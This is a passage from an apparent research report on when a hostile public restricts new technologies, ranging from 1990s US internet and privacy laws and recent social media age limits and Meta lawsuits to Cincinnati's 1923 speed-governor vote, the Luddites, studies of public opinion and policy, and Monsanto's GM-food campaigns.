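Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which addressed the Court's objections in *Reno* almost point by point. It covered only commercial websites, replaced "indecent" with material "harmful to minors", and defined that term. A court blocked the law before it took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court upheld the block five to four, reasoning that filters on home computers would restrict adults less and might work better, since they also stop foreign pornography. The litigation ended in 2009, and the law was never enforced.

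The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 instead required schools and libraries to install filters if they wanted federal discounts on internet access. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2003, partly because Congress was attaching a condition to its own money and an adult could ask a librarian to switch the filter off. The restriction has lasted, but it applies to schools and libraries and costs websites almost nothing.

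| Law | Who must comply | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| CDA indecency provisions (1996) | Anyone posting online | The Supreme Court struck them down in 1997 |
| Section 230 (1996) | Nobody, since it limits lawsuits | Still in force, with an exception for sex trafficking since 2018 |
| Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Commercial websites | Courts blocked it until it died in 2009 |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Sites that collect data from under-13s | In force since 2000 |
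| Children's Internet Protection Act (2000) | Schools and libraries that take federal discounts | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2003 |

### Privacy, where companies offered to police themselves

The dispute over personal data was more dangerous for the industry because the companies themselves were doing what people disliked. In a Business Week/Harris poll in March 1998, 53% wanted the government to pass laws on personal information online immediately, and only 19% were content to rely on voluntary standards.

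In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, surveyed about 1,400 websites. Most collected personal information, but only 14% of the commercial sites in its general sample told visitors anything about what they did with it. Companies responded with self-regulation. Dozens of them formed the Online Privacy Alliance that year and promised to publish privacy policies, while a program called TRUSTe sold seals to sites that followed its rules.

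The Clinton administration preferred self-regulation, and in 1999 the FTC told Congress that a general law wasn't needed yet. By 2000 most sites had published something about privacy, but only about a fifth of the general sample at least partly met all four of the FTC's standards (notice, choice, access and security). The commissioners then voted three to two to ask Congress for legislation. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, and by 2025 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Self-regulation had changed what companies published much faster than what they did, but that was enough for them to avoid a law in the years when one was most likely.

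Alarm about children's privacy did produce a lasting law. The FTC found that 89% of the children's sites it surveyed collected personal details, and few involved parents. Within months, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a site to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Clinton signed it on the same day as the Child Online Protection Act, which the courts later blocked. COPPA survived because it regulates what companies collect rather than what people may say, and its narrow scope probably explains why large companies hardly fought it.

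Many sites complied by declaring that under-13s couldn't join, which is why the usual minimum age on social media is 13. A child could get round the rule by entering a false date of birth.

For content, too, companies preferred to offer tools, and they backed a system of labels that browsers could read so that parents could block sites by category. After *Reno*, the White House urged companies to expand such tools and did not immediately ask Congress for another indecency law. Few sites adopted the labels, and the main labelling body abandoned the effort in 2010.

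### The Clipper chip, a backlash on the industry's side

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device designed by the National Security Agency to scramble telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and listen. Using the chip was voluntary, but the administration hoped government purchases would make it standard.

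A Time/CNN poll in 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip once they heard what it did. Computer companies also opposed it, since foreign customers were unlikely to buy equipment that Washington could unlock. The same year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around the feature that let police identify the key and still scramble their calls. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

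The defeat of the Clipper chip was the clearest victory for a hostile public in the early internet years. A firm that ignored the public would have sold the chip. The fight also got privacy campaigners and software companies used to working together against the government, and they did so again in the case against the Communications Decency Act.

### What the polls measured

Most of the alarm of the 1990s was about what strangers might show children, and the public generally liked the technology itself. In a 1999 survey by National Public Radio, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School, nearly nine in ten Americans said computers had made life better, while more than four in five were concerned about pornography reaching children online.

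A parent could want somebody to stop the pornographers without objecting to America Online, which advertised its parental controls. The 53% who wanted privacy laws came closer to complaining about companies. But wanting a law is much milder than a backlash like the German campaigns against nuclear reactors, and no large movement boycotted websites or voted on the issue of data collection.

### Age checks return

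The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025, twenty-eight years after *Reno*. The law required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a majority of six that adults have no constitutional right to avoid proving their age, so the law burdened them only incidentally and faced a less strict test than the one in *Reno*.

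Thomas left the decisions on the two earlier laws in place, distinguishing those laws from the Texas one and stressing how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two others, answered that Texas was restricting lawful speech because of its content, so the Court should have applied the stricter test. Whichever side was right, O'Connor's condition had been met, because software could now tell adults from children. The ruling concerned pornography, and lower courts have disagreed about state laws that require age checks for social media.

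*Reno* doesn't bind governments outside the United States. Australia's parliament passed a law in 2024 that requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and it took effect in December 2025. By June 2026, five other countries had some form of age rule in force, according to the Guardian's *Six countries have implemented social media age restriction policies* (2026). Britain's government announced a ban that month, according to Associated Press' *Britain is banning children from using social media*. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes Australia's law as the model for many countries. Daily Sabah's *Australia to Europe* gives details for Indonesia, Malaysia and Norway.

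| Country | Rule | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| Indonesia | No accounts under 16 on "high risk" platforms | Gradual removal since 28 March |
| Malaysia | Ban under 16 | In force |
| Brazil | Under-16s must link accounts to a guardian | In force |
| China | Limits on access and screen time by age | In force |
| Vietnam | Restrictions by age | In force |
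| France | No access under 15 | Passed in July, due to apply by September |
| Britain | Ban under 16, default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds | Due in spring 2027 |
| Norway | Ban for children | Bill due by the end of the year |

Not all of these count as victories for a backlash. China's government limits online life for its own reasons, whatever parents think.

The Australian law has so far changed children's habits very little. Researchers led by Australia's University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 from before the law to three months after it. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account. The sample is small and teenagers may misreport what they do, but eSafety,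 the Australian regulator, found a similar share in a survey of more than 4,000 people: more than eight in ten, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026).

Enforcement has been slow because the regulator, eSafety, must prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps. In March 2026 it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on some of them by the middle of the year (eSafety, 2026). The commissioner later told senators that the agency had seen some improvement but had no "fine-issuing button" (eSafety, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). By 19 August, eSafety had started no penalty proceedings and had told a Senate inquiry that it would probably lose in court because it couldn't force companies to hand over key documents (MLex, 2026).

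The government has proposed to grant that power and to double the maximum fine to A$99 million (about US$70 million). The proposal, set out in *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* from the Prime Minister of Australia, would extend the power to app stores and age-checking firms. A binding restriction may place little burden on companies if they can satisfy it on paper, though this one is less than a year old and the government is tightening it.

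### How juries got past Section 230

American law reached social media through the courts. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, which owns Instagram, knew that the app could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

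Section 230 would have blocked a claim that Meta was responsible for a harmful post, so the lawyers challenged what the company had built instead. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over its own conduct in designing its products, not as a publisher. In Los Angeles, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman who sued Meta and YouTube over a childhood addiction focused on features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

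The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent on 25 March 2026 and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, with Meta to pay 70% of it. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) called the sum tiny for such companies. Both have appealed. The verdict matters more as a test, because thousands of people and about 1,200 school districts have similar cases pending, according to *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026).

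In New Mexico the same month, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law, and at $5,000 each the penalty came to $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to repair the harm to young people, and ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. But he refused to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes him as saying that such an order could put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage against competitors and might breach Section 230 and the First Amendment. He thought features that the whole industry uses were a matter for legislators. Section 230 no longer kept Meta out of court, but it still limited what the court could order.

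The largest result came on 26 August, in the second week of the trial of the 2023 suit. Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, or about $18 billion with Texas included. Only Florida, which thought the deal too weak, and New Mexico stayed out. The main terms appear in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office:

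- Users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Meta may not show them counts of likes, or filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Meta must check ages more thoroughly, and an independent auditor will report to the states.

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the agreement for the 29 states in that suit, so it is a binding restriction even though no legislature passed it. One of the claims Meta paid to settle was based on COPPA, the narrowest law of the 1990s.

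The $17 billion deal is more affordable for Meta than it looks. Spread over ten years, the money comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About 30% is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay as much between them, and the daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour only if other platforms agree to similar terms. Two days after the announcement, they had said nothing (Swift, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*).

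### What had changed since 1997

In 1995 the evidence was a student's count of other people's pictures, and critics found serious flaws in it within weeks. In 2021 the evidence came from inside Meta and concerned the company's own product. Both stories drew public attention to the issue, but only the second identified a company that angry parents could sue.

Politicians never split over the internet in the way that Kolb's theory of protest requires. In the 1990s both parties welcomed the internet and objected to pornography. The attorneys general who later sued Meta also came from both parties. The parties had gone from agreeing in the industry's favor to agreeing against it. This suggests that an industry's opponents need a split among politicians mainly to break a consensus that protects the industry, and don't need one if the consensus turns against it.

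Access to the courts explains most of why alarm about the early internet produced so little lasting law in the United States. Companies and civil liberties groups successfully challenged the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act, and Section 230 then kept injured users from taking their claims to a jury. Claims about product design have since reopened that route. In Australia and Britain, a parliamentary majority was enough to pass restrictions.

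In both periods, with one brief exception, there was no intermediary buyer, like a supermarket, that could stop supplying the product to the public. The exception came in December 1995, when CompuServe, under investigation by prosecutors in Bavaria, cut off about 200 sex-related discussion groups for its customers worldwide because it could not block them only in Germany. It restored most of them within weeks, after protests. Social media companies sell to many advertisers and give the service to users free, so there is no retailer in between that could withdraw it.

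Sunk investment doesn't explain why restricting the internet industry failed in 1996, when it was small, and began to succeed in 2026, when it was enormous. The restrictions also differed in scope. The CDA could have made ordinary conversation between adults a crime, while a two-hour limit for teenagers leaves nearly all of Meta's business alone. The New Mexico judge stopped short of remedies that would have cut into the features that keep every user scrolling.

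## How often does a hostile public lose?

Historians and campaigners remember Germany's reactors and Europe's GM crops because the opponents won. Few people write about campaigns that collapsed early. Nobody has counted how many technologies met a hostile public and spread anyway, so the overall rate of defeat is unknown. Partial counts suggest that organised opposition is much rarer than the famous cases imply.

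The sociologist Doug McAdam calls the usual mistake "selection on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. For example, someone who studies only strikes can't learn why most workplaces never have one.

### Twenty communities with something to object to

McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes a study that avoids this problem. Between 2006 and 2011, McAdam and Hilary Boudet compared 20 American communities where companies proposed large energy projects. They chose places where the federal government saw a significant environmental risk and required a formal review, whether or not people had protested. Residents in all 20 communities therefore had a reason to object.

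Only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, and McAdam considers even that one short-lived and tame. He and Boudet counted 28 protests, 24 of them in that community, with no arrests, injuries or damage to property. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. Their book, *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, argues that researchers had exaggerated how common movements are and how much change they cause.

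In the chapter *Does Opposition Matter?*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) report that opposition affected the projects, though they had expected it to make almost no difference because there was so little protest. A community's failure to mobilise was enough by itself to explain why regulators approved a project. Mobilisation alone did not explain rejections, but it was an important part of the combinations that did. They must have counted much milder activity than a full movement as mobilisation, since only one community had a movement. Whether a company went on to build its project depended mostly on the energy market, much as the fate of American reactors did.

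Wind farms provide a larger sample. Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues searched news articles about 1,184 American wind projects from 2000 to 2016 and found opposition to 197 of them, or 17% (*Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, 2023). In Canada they found it in 41 of 231. They counted lawsuits, attempts to pass restrictive laws, protests and even letters to the editor as opposition. Where newspapers gave the size of an American protest, the median was 23 people. Polls typically found that more than 80% of the public supported more wind power.

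These figures leave out some of the opponents' successes. Most projects in the American data were close to completion, and when Stokes and her co-authors checked a separate list, they found 25 opposed projects that their data had missed, all but one of which had been canceled.

Looking only at disputed projects gives a very different impression. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) covers 649 energy projects around the world that met resistance, and reports that more than a quarter were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Suppose a sixth of all projects meet opposition and a quarter of those are stopped or delayed. Opposition would then have affected about one project in 24. The two fractions come from sets of projects too different for this to be a real estimate, but someone who read only about the disputes would put the figure at one in four.

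### Cincinnati votes on the speed of cars

Anger at cars in American cities was much more widespread than opposition to most wind farms. Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. According to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a radio programme featuring Norton, half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under 16. Dozens of cities held parades in memory of the dead children. A St Louis newspaper printed a cartoon of a driver kneeling before a car and offering it a bowl of children's bodies.

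The law largely favored pedestrians. People had always walked and played in the street, and most judges thought cars, as the newcomers, should give way. An Illinois judge struck down a town's rule requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks, and juries usually made the driver pay. In a survey published in 1926, two out of three police chiefs wanted their cities to require speed governors, which stop a car from exceeding a set speed.

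In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors in cars that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Norton told the radio programme that he could not swear every signature was real. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, the proposal lost in November 1923 by 92,427 votes to 14,012, winning only a third as many votes as it had signatures.

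Money accounts for some of the gap. The campaign for the governors spent $1,392.66, all of it from a manufacturer named Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old with his car in 1915. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including large companies, and bought full-page advertisements. They warned that the law would build "a wall around the city" by keeping out every visitor whose car had no governor, and pointed out that a driver could defeat the device by coasting downhill in neutral.

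But a five-to-one advantage in spending seems too small to explain a defeat of nearly seven to one. Voters who disliked speeding cars also heard the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all oppose the law. And people could sign a petition without committing to fit a device to their own car.

### How the pedestrian came to share the blame

The motor industry won easily, but the petition frightened it. Car makers, dealers and motor clubs had usually supported city safety campaigns, even though some had parade floats that showed cars as demons. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned in 1920 that publicity about deaths could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". After Cincinnati, others in the industry agreed with him that they had to change people's minds about what streets were for.

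Motor clubs and their allies put much of their effort into spreading the insult "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jay walker" was originally someone who got in the way on the pavement. The clubs and their allies applied the word to anyone who crossed the road in the wrong place. In several cities, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that they had been jaywalking, and one Michigan couple collected about 15 by crossing wherever they liked. At a parade in New York, a slow Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker.

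In Los Angeles, E. B. Lefferts of the Automobile Club of Southern California helped get a law against jaywalking passed in 1924. He then asked the police to embarrass offenders rather than arrest them. He thought arrests would make people indignant, while ridicule would make onlookers cross more carefully. Newspapers reported that pedestrians changed their habits within weeks.

Public hostility to cars faded even as deaths from them rose. By 1930, according to Norton's *What Are Streets For?* (2008), most people accepted that streets were chiefly for cars, though most city families still did not own one. Cincinnati recorded 103 deaths from cars in 1923, the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934.

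Norton argues in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that the industry won acceptance for the car through laws, social norms and engineering standards, and that neither a democratic majority nor a free market chose this change. He rejects the popular account in which Americans fell in love with the car. He shows convincingly that the industry set out to shift the blame. It is harder to say how much its campaign achieved, because a new Model T cost only about $300 by 1920 and many people who had resented drivers were becoming drivers. The Cincinnati vote is also a difficulty for his argument, since a large majority sided with the motorists. But they were voting on one severe device, and could reject it while still blaming drivers for deaths.

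Two of the five conditions for restriction were clearly present in Cincinnati, but they were not enough. The issue was salient, and citizens could put a law on the ballot themselves. However, the city's leaders were not divided, and no intermediary buyer could refuse cars the way supermarkets refused GM food, because drivers bought their cars from dealers who wanted to sell them.

### The Luddites and the army

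English textile workers in the early nineteenth century could not put a law on the ballot, few of them could vote, and unions were illegal. Croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, had first asked Parliament to enforce old laws, one of which restricted a finishing machine called the gig mill. Parliament suspended those laws and then repealed them in 1809.

In March 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames at night. They objected less to the machine, which was about two centuries old, than to employers who used it to make cheap, badly finished stockings and who cut their pay. The knitters broke about a thousand frames in a year, often in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where croppers destroyed shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where the targets were steam-powered looms.

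The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites. The historian Eric Hobsbawm noted in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that this was a larger army than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made breaking a frame punishable by death. Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, but he had few allies. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York for their part in the Yorkshire attacks and related crimes. The knitters also tried lawful means again in 1812, with a bill to regulate their trade, which the Commons passed but the Lords rejected.

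The machines spread quickly afterwards. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites the croppers' own figures for Yorkshire. Between 1806 and 1817 the number of gig mills rose from 5 to 72, and the number of shears driven by machinery from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only some.

The Luddites had no access point and almost no friends in Parliament, so their defeat fits Kolb's view that movements seldom get far against a united elite. But English machine breakers did not always lose. In 1830 farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The government hanged 19 of them and transported hundreds to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged this the most effective machine breaking of the century, because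 the threshing machines did not come back on the old scale. Labour was cheap and many farmers gained little from the machines, so they lost far less by giving them up than a mill owner would have.

### Does policy follow opinion?

Political scientists who study many issues at once find that the public influences policy more often than the Luddites' defeat would suggest. Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, covered studies in leading journals that measured this influence. The studies found an effect about three-quarters of the time. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained when researchers accounted for the activities of parties, interest groups and elites.

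However, the selection problem affects these studies too. Scholars need polls to measure opinion, and pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news. A review of such studies therefore includes too many issues on which politicians were already paying attention to voters. Burstein cautioned that his conclusions might not apply to other issues.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is much gloomier. It found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on national policy once the views of the affluent and of major interest groups were taken into account. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people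 with a middle income and of people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which side the major interest groups took.

Critics who reanalysed the same data objected mainly that rich and middle-income people usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir argued in a 2015 reanalysis that the original statistical model would understate the influence of middle-income people even if that influence were real.

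Gilens and Page reply that a group can often get what it wants without having any power, because somebody powerful happens to want the same thing. The critics are right that the data can't show that ordinary Americans have no influence. But agreement between groups doesn't show that ordinary Americans do have influence, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Gilens and Page also found that American policy changes slowly. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The critics did not overturn this finding, and it matters more for technology. Slow change helps opponents of a reactor that still needs a licence but hurts opponents of a product already on sale.

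Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because the subject was technical, voters ignored it, and politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. Those advantages count for less on a subject that makes people angry, such as executive pay. Culpepper's argument fits Burstein's finding about salience, and it suggests that a hostile public may lose many disputes because it never notices them.

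### Protest with and without allies

Marco Giugni, a political scientist in Geneva, asked whether protest adds anything once opinion and political allies are in the picture. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, counted protests by the American ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995 and compared them with government spending and other measures of policy. He tested three possibilities:

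- Protest changes policy directly.
- Protest first wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy.
- Protest works only when allies in government or a favourable public are already present at the same time.

The third fitted best, though he concluded that movements have little effect on policy overall.

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, then reanalysed data from the United States, Italy and Switzerland using a method that looks for combinations of conditions rather than average effects. They divided the period into 30 episodes and recorded for each whether protest was strong, how favourable opinion was, and whether policy changed within two years, or five for nuclear power. The following table divides their episodes at 50 on the opinion measure.

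| Protest | Opinion measure | Episodes | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 or more | 8 | 5 |
| Strong | Below 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak | 50 or more | 4 | 1 |
| Weak | Below 50 | 12 | 5 |

Policy changed in 5 of the 14 episodes with strong protest and in 6 of the 16 without it, so protest by itself made no visible difference. Policy never changed when protest was strong but the public was not favourable. The five changes in the bottom row all concerned military policy, which governments had many other reasons to change. The numbers are small, and coding a few episodes differently could blur the pattern.

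The issue mattered too. Ecology movements did best, anti-nuclear movements second, and peace movements had no clear effect. Giugni argues that this is because governments have less freedom over foreign policy, where other countries constrain them, and resist hardest when a demand threatens what they see as the state's core interests. He counts nuclear power among these interests.

His figures may understate what anti-nuclear movements achieved, because the 2009 article measures nuclear policy by how much electricity reactors produced, and that output can keep rising for years after utilities stop ordering new reactors.

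### Estimates of how much protest changed the odds

In 2023 the researcher Charlie Harrison estimated the effect of protest in cases where governments or universities had held back a technology. Each estimate is the probability of the restraint with protests minus its probability without them. For example, if Europe had a 40% chance of halting GM approvals without protest and an 80% chance with it, the effect would be 40 percentage points.

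| Restraint | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's tighter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on approving GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's shift towards arms control in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment on reflecting sunlight | 10–30 |
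| Germany's nuclear phase-out after 2011 | 10–30 |
| First bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, though he had studied the GM campaign for longer. He said he might have missed important history and disclosed that he had joined protests against AI. He also revised his first version after a reader pointed out that it exaggerated the effect by treating the restraint as certain once people protested. The ranges are best read as one informed person's guesses.

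Even if every range were right, Harrison's list could not show how often a hostile public wins, because he chose only cases in which somebody held the technology back. That excludes Cincinnati's speed governors and the Luddites. His figures are estimates of how much protest contributed to each restraint. McAdam and Boudet's 20 communities are a better guide to how often people protest at all.

Harrison meant his cases as precedents for slowing down AI, but several readers doubted that they were. One argued that no company in these cases would have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments had not considered any of the technologies as important to national competition as AI. The reader thought railways were a closer match. Harrison replied that the stakes had often been high. Germany's decision in 2010 to let its reactors run longer was worth about €73 billion to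 the power companies, and the government reversed it within months. He conceded that AI mattered more strategically than the technologies in his cases. At the time he put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion, and far more money has gone into AI since.

Another reader pointed out that CFCs, fossil fuels and GM crops were already in use when societies restricted them, whereas people who fear very powerful AI want to stop it before anyone uses it. Harrison agreed, and thought the sunlight experiments were the closest comparison. But universities ran those experiments with little money at stake, and he expected universities to give in to public pressure more easily than large companies would.

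## What did companies do about public hostility, and did it work?

Companies usually fight back against public hostility because they could lose their business, whereas a university loses little by cancelling a small experiment. The motor industry shifted the blame for road deaths onto pedestrians. Monsanto, whose genes were in most of the early GM crops, tried more methods than any other company, and leaks to its opponents revealed how some of them turned out.

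### Monsanto advertises in Britain

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain. It ran them for three months, promising that GM food was safe and useful and inviting readers to ask its opponents for another opinion, according to Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation*. The company was aiming at richer, better-connected people.

Prince Charles, an organic farmer, took up the invitation to debate. He wrote in the Daily Telegraph that nobody knew the long-term consequences of GM crops for health or the environment. *Counter Spun* (Monbiot, 1998), a column hostile to Monsanto, reported that within a day almost every British news outlet was taking the risks seriously.

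Monsanto hired Stan Greenberg, a pollster for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to track opinion. Greenpeace obtained his confidential analysis, which Monsanto confirmed was genuine. *Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reports that 35% of Britons called GM food unacceptable in 1997, 44% before the summer of 1998, and 51% after it. BioWorld gives the first figure as 38% and says the share who felt extremely negative rose from 20% to a third. Greenberg wrote that the collapse of public support had "overwhelmed" the campaign.

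The campaign clearly failed, but these figures can't show that it backfired. Opposition was already rising before the advertisements appeared. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, dates the change of mood to 1996, the year of the BSE announcement. No part of Britain went without the advertisements for comparison, and support might have fallen even faster without them.

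The extracts in edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* suggest why reassuring the public was so hard. Support fell when Greenberg's researchers told focus groups that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. Members of Parliament were much friendlier, with 70% of those he surveyed reacting positively to GM food.

But supermarkets, not politicians, decided what shops sold. In late September 1998, interviewers spoke to senior staff at six supermarket chains, who resented Monsanto for leaving them to win over the public. Greenberg described them as "very open to a moratorium that would get them off the front lines". In February 1999, a dispute about unpublished research on rats fed GM potatoes kept GM food at the top of the British news for more than a week, and by the end of April the largest chains had dropped GM ingredients.

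Monsanto was embarrassed again in August 1999, when Britain's advertising regulator upheld four complaints about the company's advertisements and dismissed the rest. One advertisement claimed that Monsanto had tested its crops rigorously throughout its 20 years in biotechnology. McCann (1999), in *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*, reported that before 1983 the company's research had not covered effects on people or the environment. Monsanto (1999) apologised and said it had perhaps not allowed enough for cultural differences between Britain and the United States. Kate Fish, a Monsanto vice-president, was blunter about the company's response to Greenpeace in Europe. "We sent over our American scientists and lawyers," she told a conference, as Skapinker reported.

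### Monsanto apologises and gives something up

By the summer of 1999 the hostility was affecting investors. Deutsche Bank had advised its clients to sell Monsanto shares, which lost 35% of their value in a year when Wall Street rose 30%, according to Vidal (1999). Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that had put more than $100 million into GM research, told Monsanto's board that the company needed honesty and full disclosure rather than a new public relations campaign.

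Conway also asked Monsanto to give up sterile-seed technology, which its opponents called "Terminator". Plants with this trait would produce seed that could not grow, so farmers could not save part of the harvest to sow the next year. Many farmers in poor countries depend on saved seed.

On 4 October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised never to sell sterile-seed technology (*Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, 1999). He conceded very little, because Monsanto did not yet own the technology, which it would have acquired in a merger. He also said it was at least five years from the market and might not work, and he kept open the option of switching off only the added gene in saved seed.

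That week Shapiro spoke by video link to a Greenpeace conference in London. According to the account published by International Information Programs, he said that Monsanto had seen its job as persuading people and that "too often we forgot to listen".

The promise did not satisfy Monsanto's opponents. ETC Group, which had led the fight against sterile seed, turned at once to the related technologies that Monsanto had kept (*Terminator Terminated?*, 1999). A Canadian farmers' leader called the promise welcome news "in a very small sort of way" (The Western Producer, *Halt on terminator gene gets critics reevaluating*). Greenpeace's campaign leader offered to help Monsanto become an organic company (Lambrecht, Samuel and Dine, 1999, *Greenpeace urges Monsanto to take an organic turn*). Kingsnorth (1999, *Bob's Box of Tricks*) dismissed Shapiro's contrition as a new public relations ploy.

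Monsanto's promise to farmers not to sell sterile seed settled one dispute, because no company has ever sold it. But Gerald Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, points out that the seed's commercial value was uncertain and that hardly anyone saw any merit in it, so Monsanto may have lost nothing by giving it up. European shoppers had mostly been objecting to the soya in their bread, and Monsanto offered only to listen to those objections. In 2000 campaigners obtained another internal report, about the company's work with regulators in 20 countries. According to GMWatch's *Monsanto's desperate propaganda exposed*, the campaigners concluded that Monsanto had almost given up on persuading the British public.

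### Outspending the other side in California

American opponents of GM food had more success asking for labels than for bans. Surveys collected in *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* found that about 90% of Americans wanted GM food labelled. In 2012 campaigners in California put the question to voters as Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most food containing GM ingredients. Companies feared that other states would copy it.

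Monsanto gave $8.1 million to defeat California's Proposition 37, and DuPont, another seed maker, gave $5.4 million, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?*. Food manufacturers such as PepsiCo and Nestlé also contributed. *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37* (McFadden and Lusk, 2013) puts the opponents' total at almost $45 million and the supporters' at almost $11 million.

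Polls repeatedly put support for California's 2012 measure to label genetically modified food at around 70% until less than a month before the vote. The opponents then began advertising on television, and within two weeks support in one poll had fallen 13 points, to 48%, according to Common Dreams' *Big Ag Ad Blitz Puts GMO Labeling in Jeopardy* (2012). In November the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. The opponents had spent about $7 for each vote they won, and the supporters less than $2. An organiser of the campaign for labelling said her side "couldn't get up on the air", according to WGBH's *California Rejects Labeling of Genetically Modified Food* (2012).

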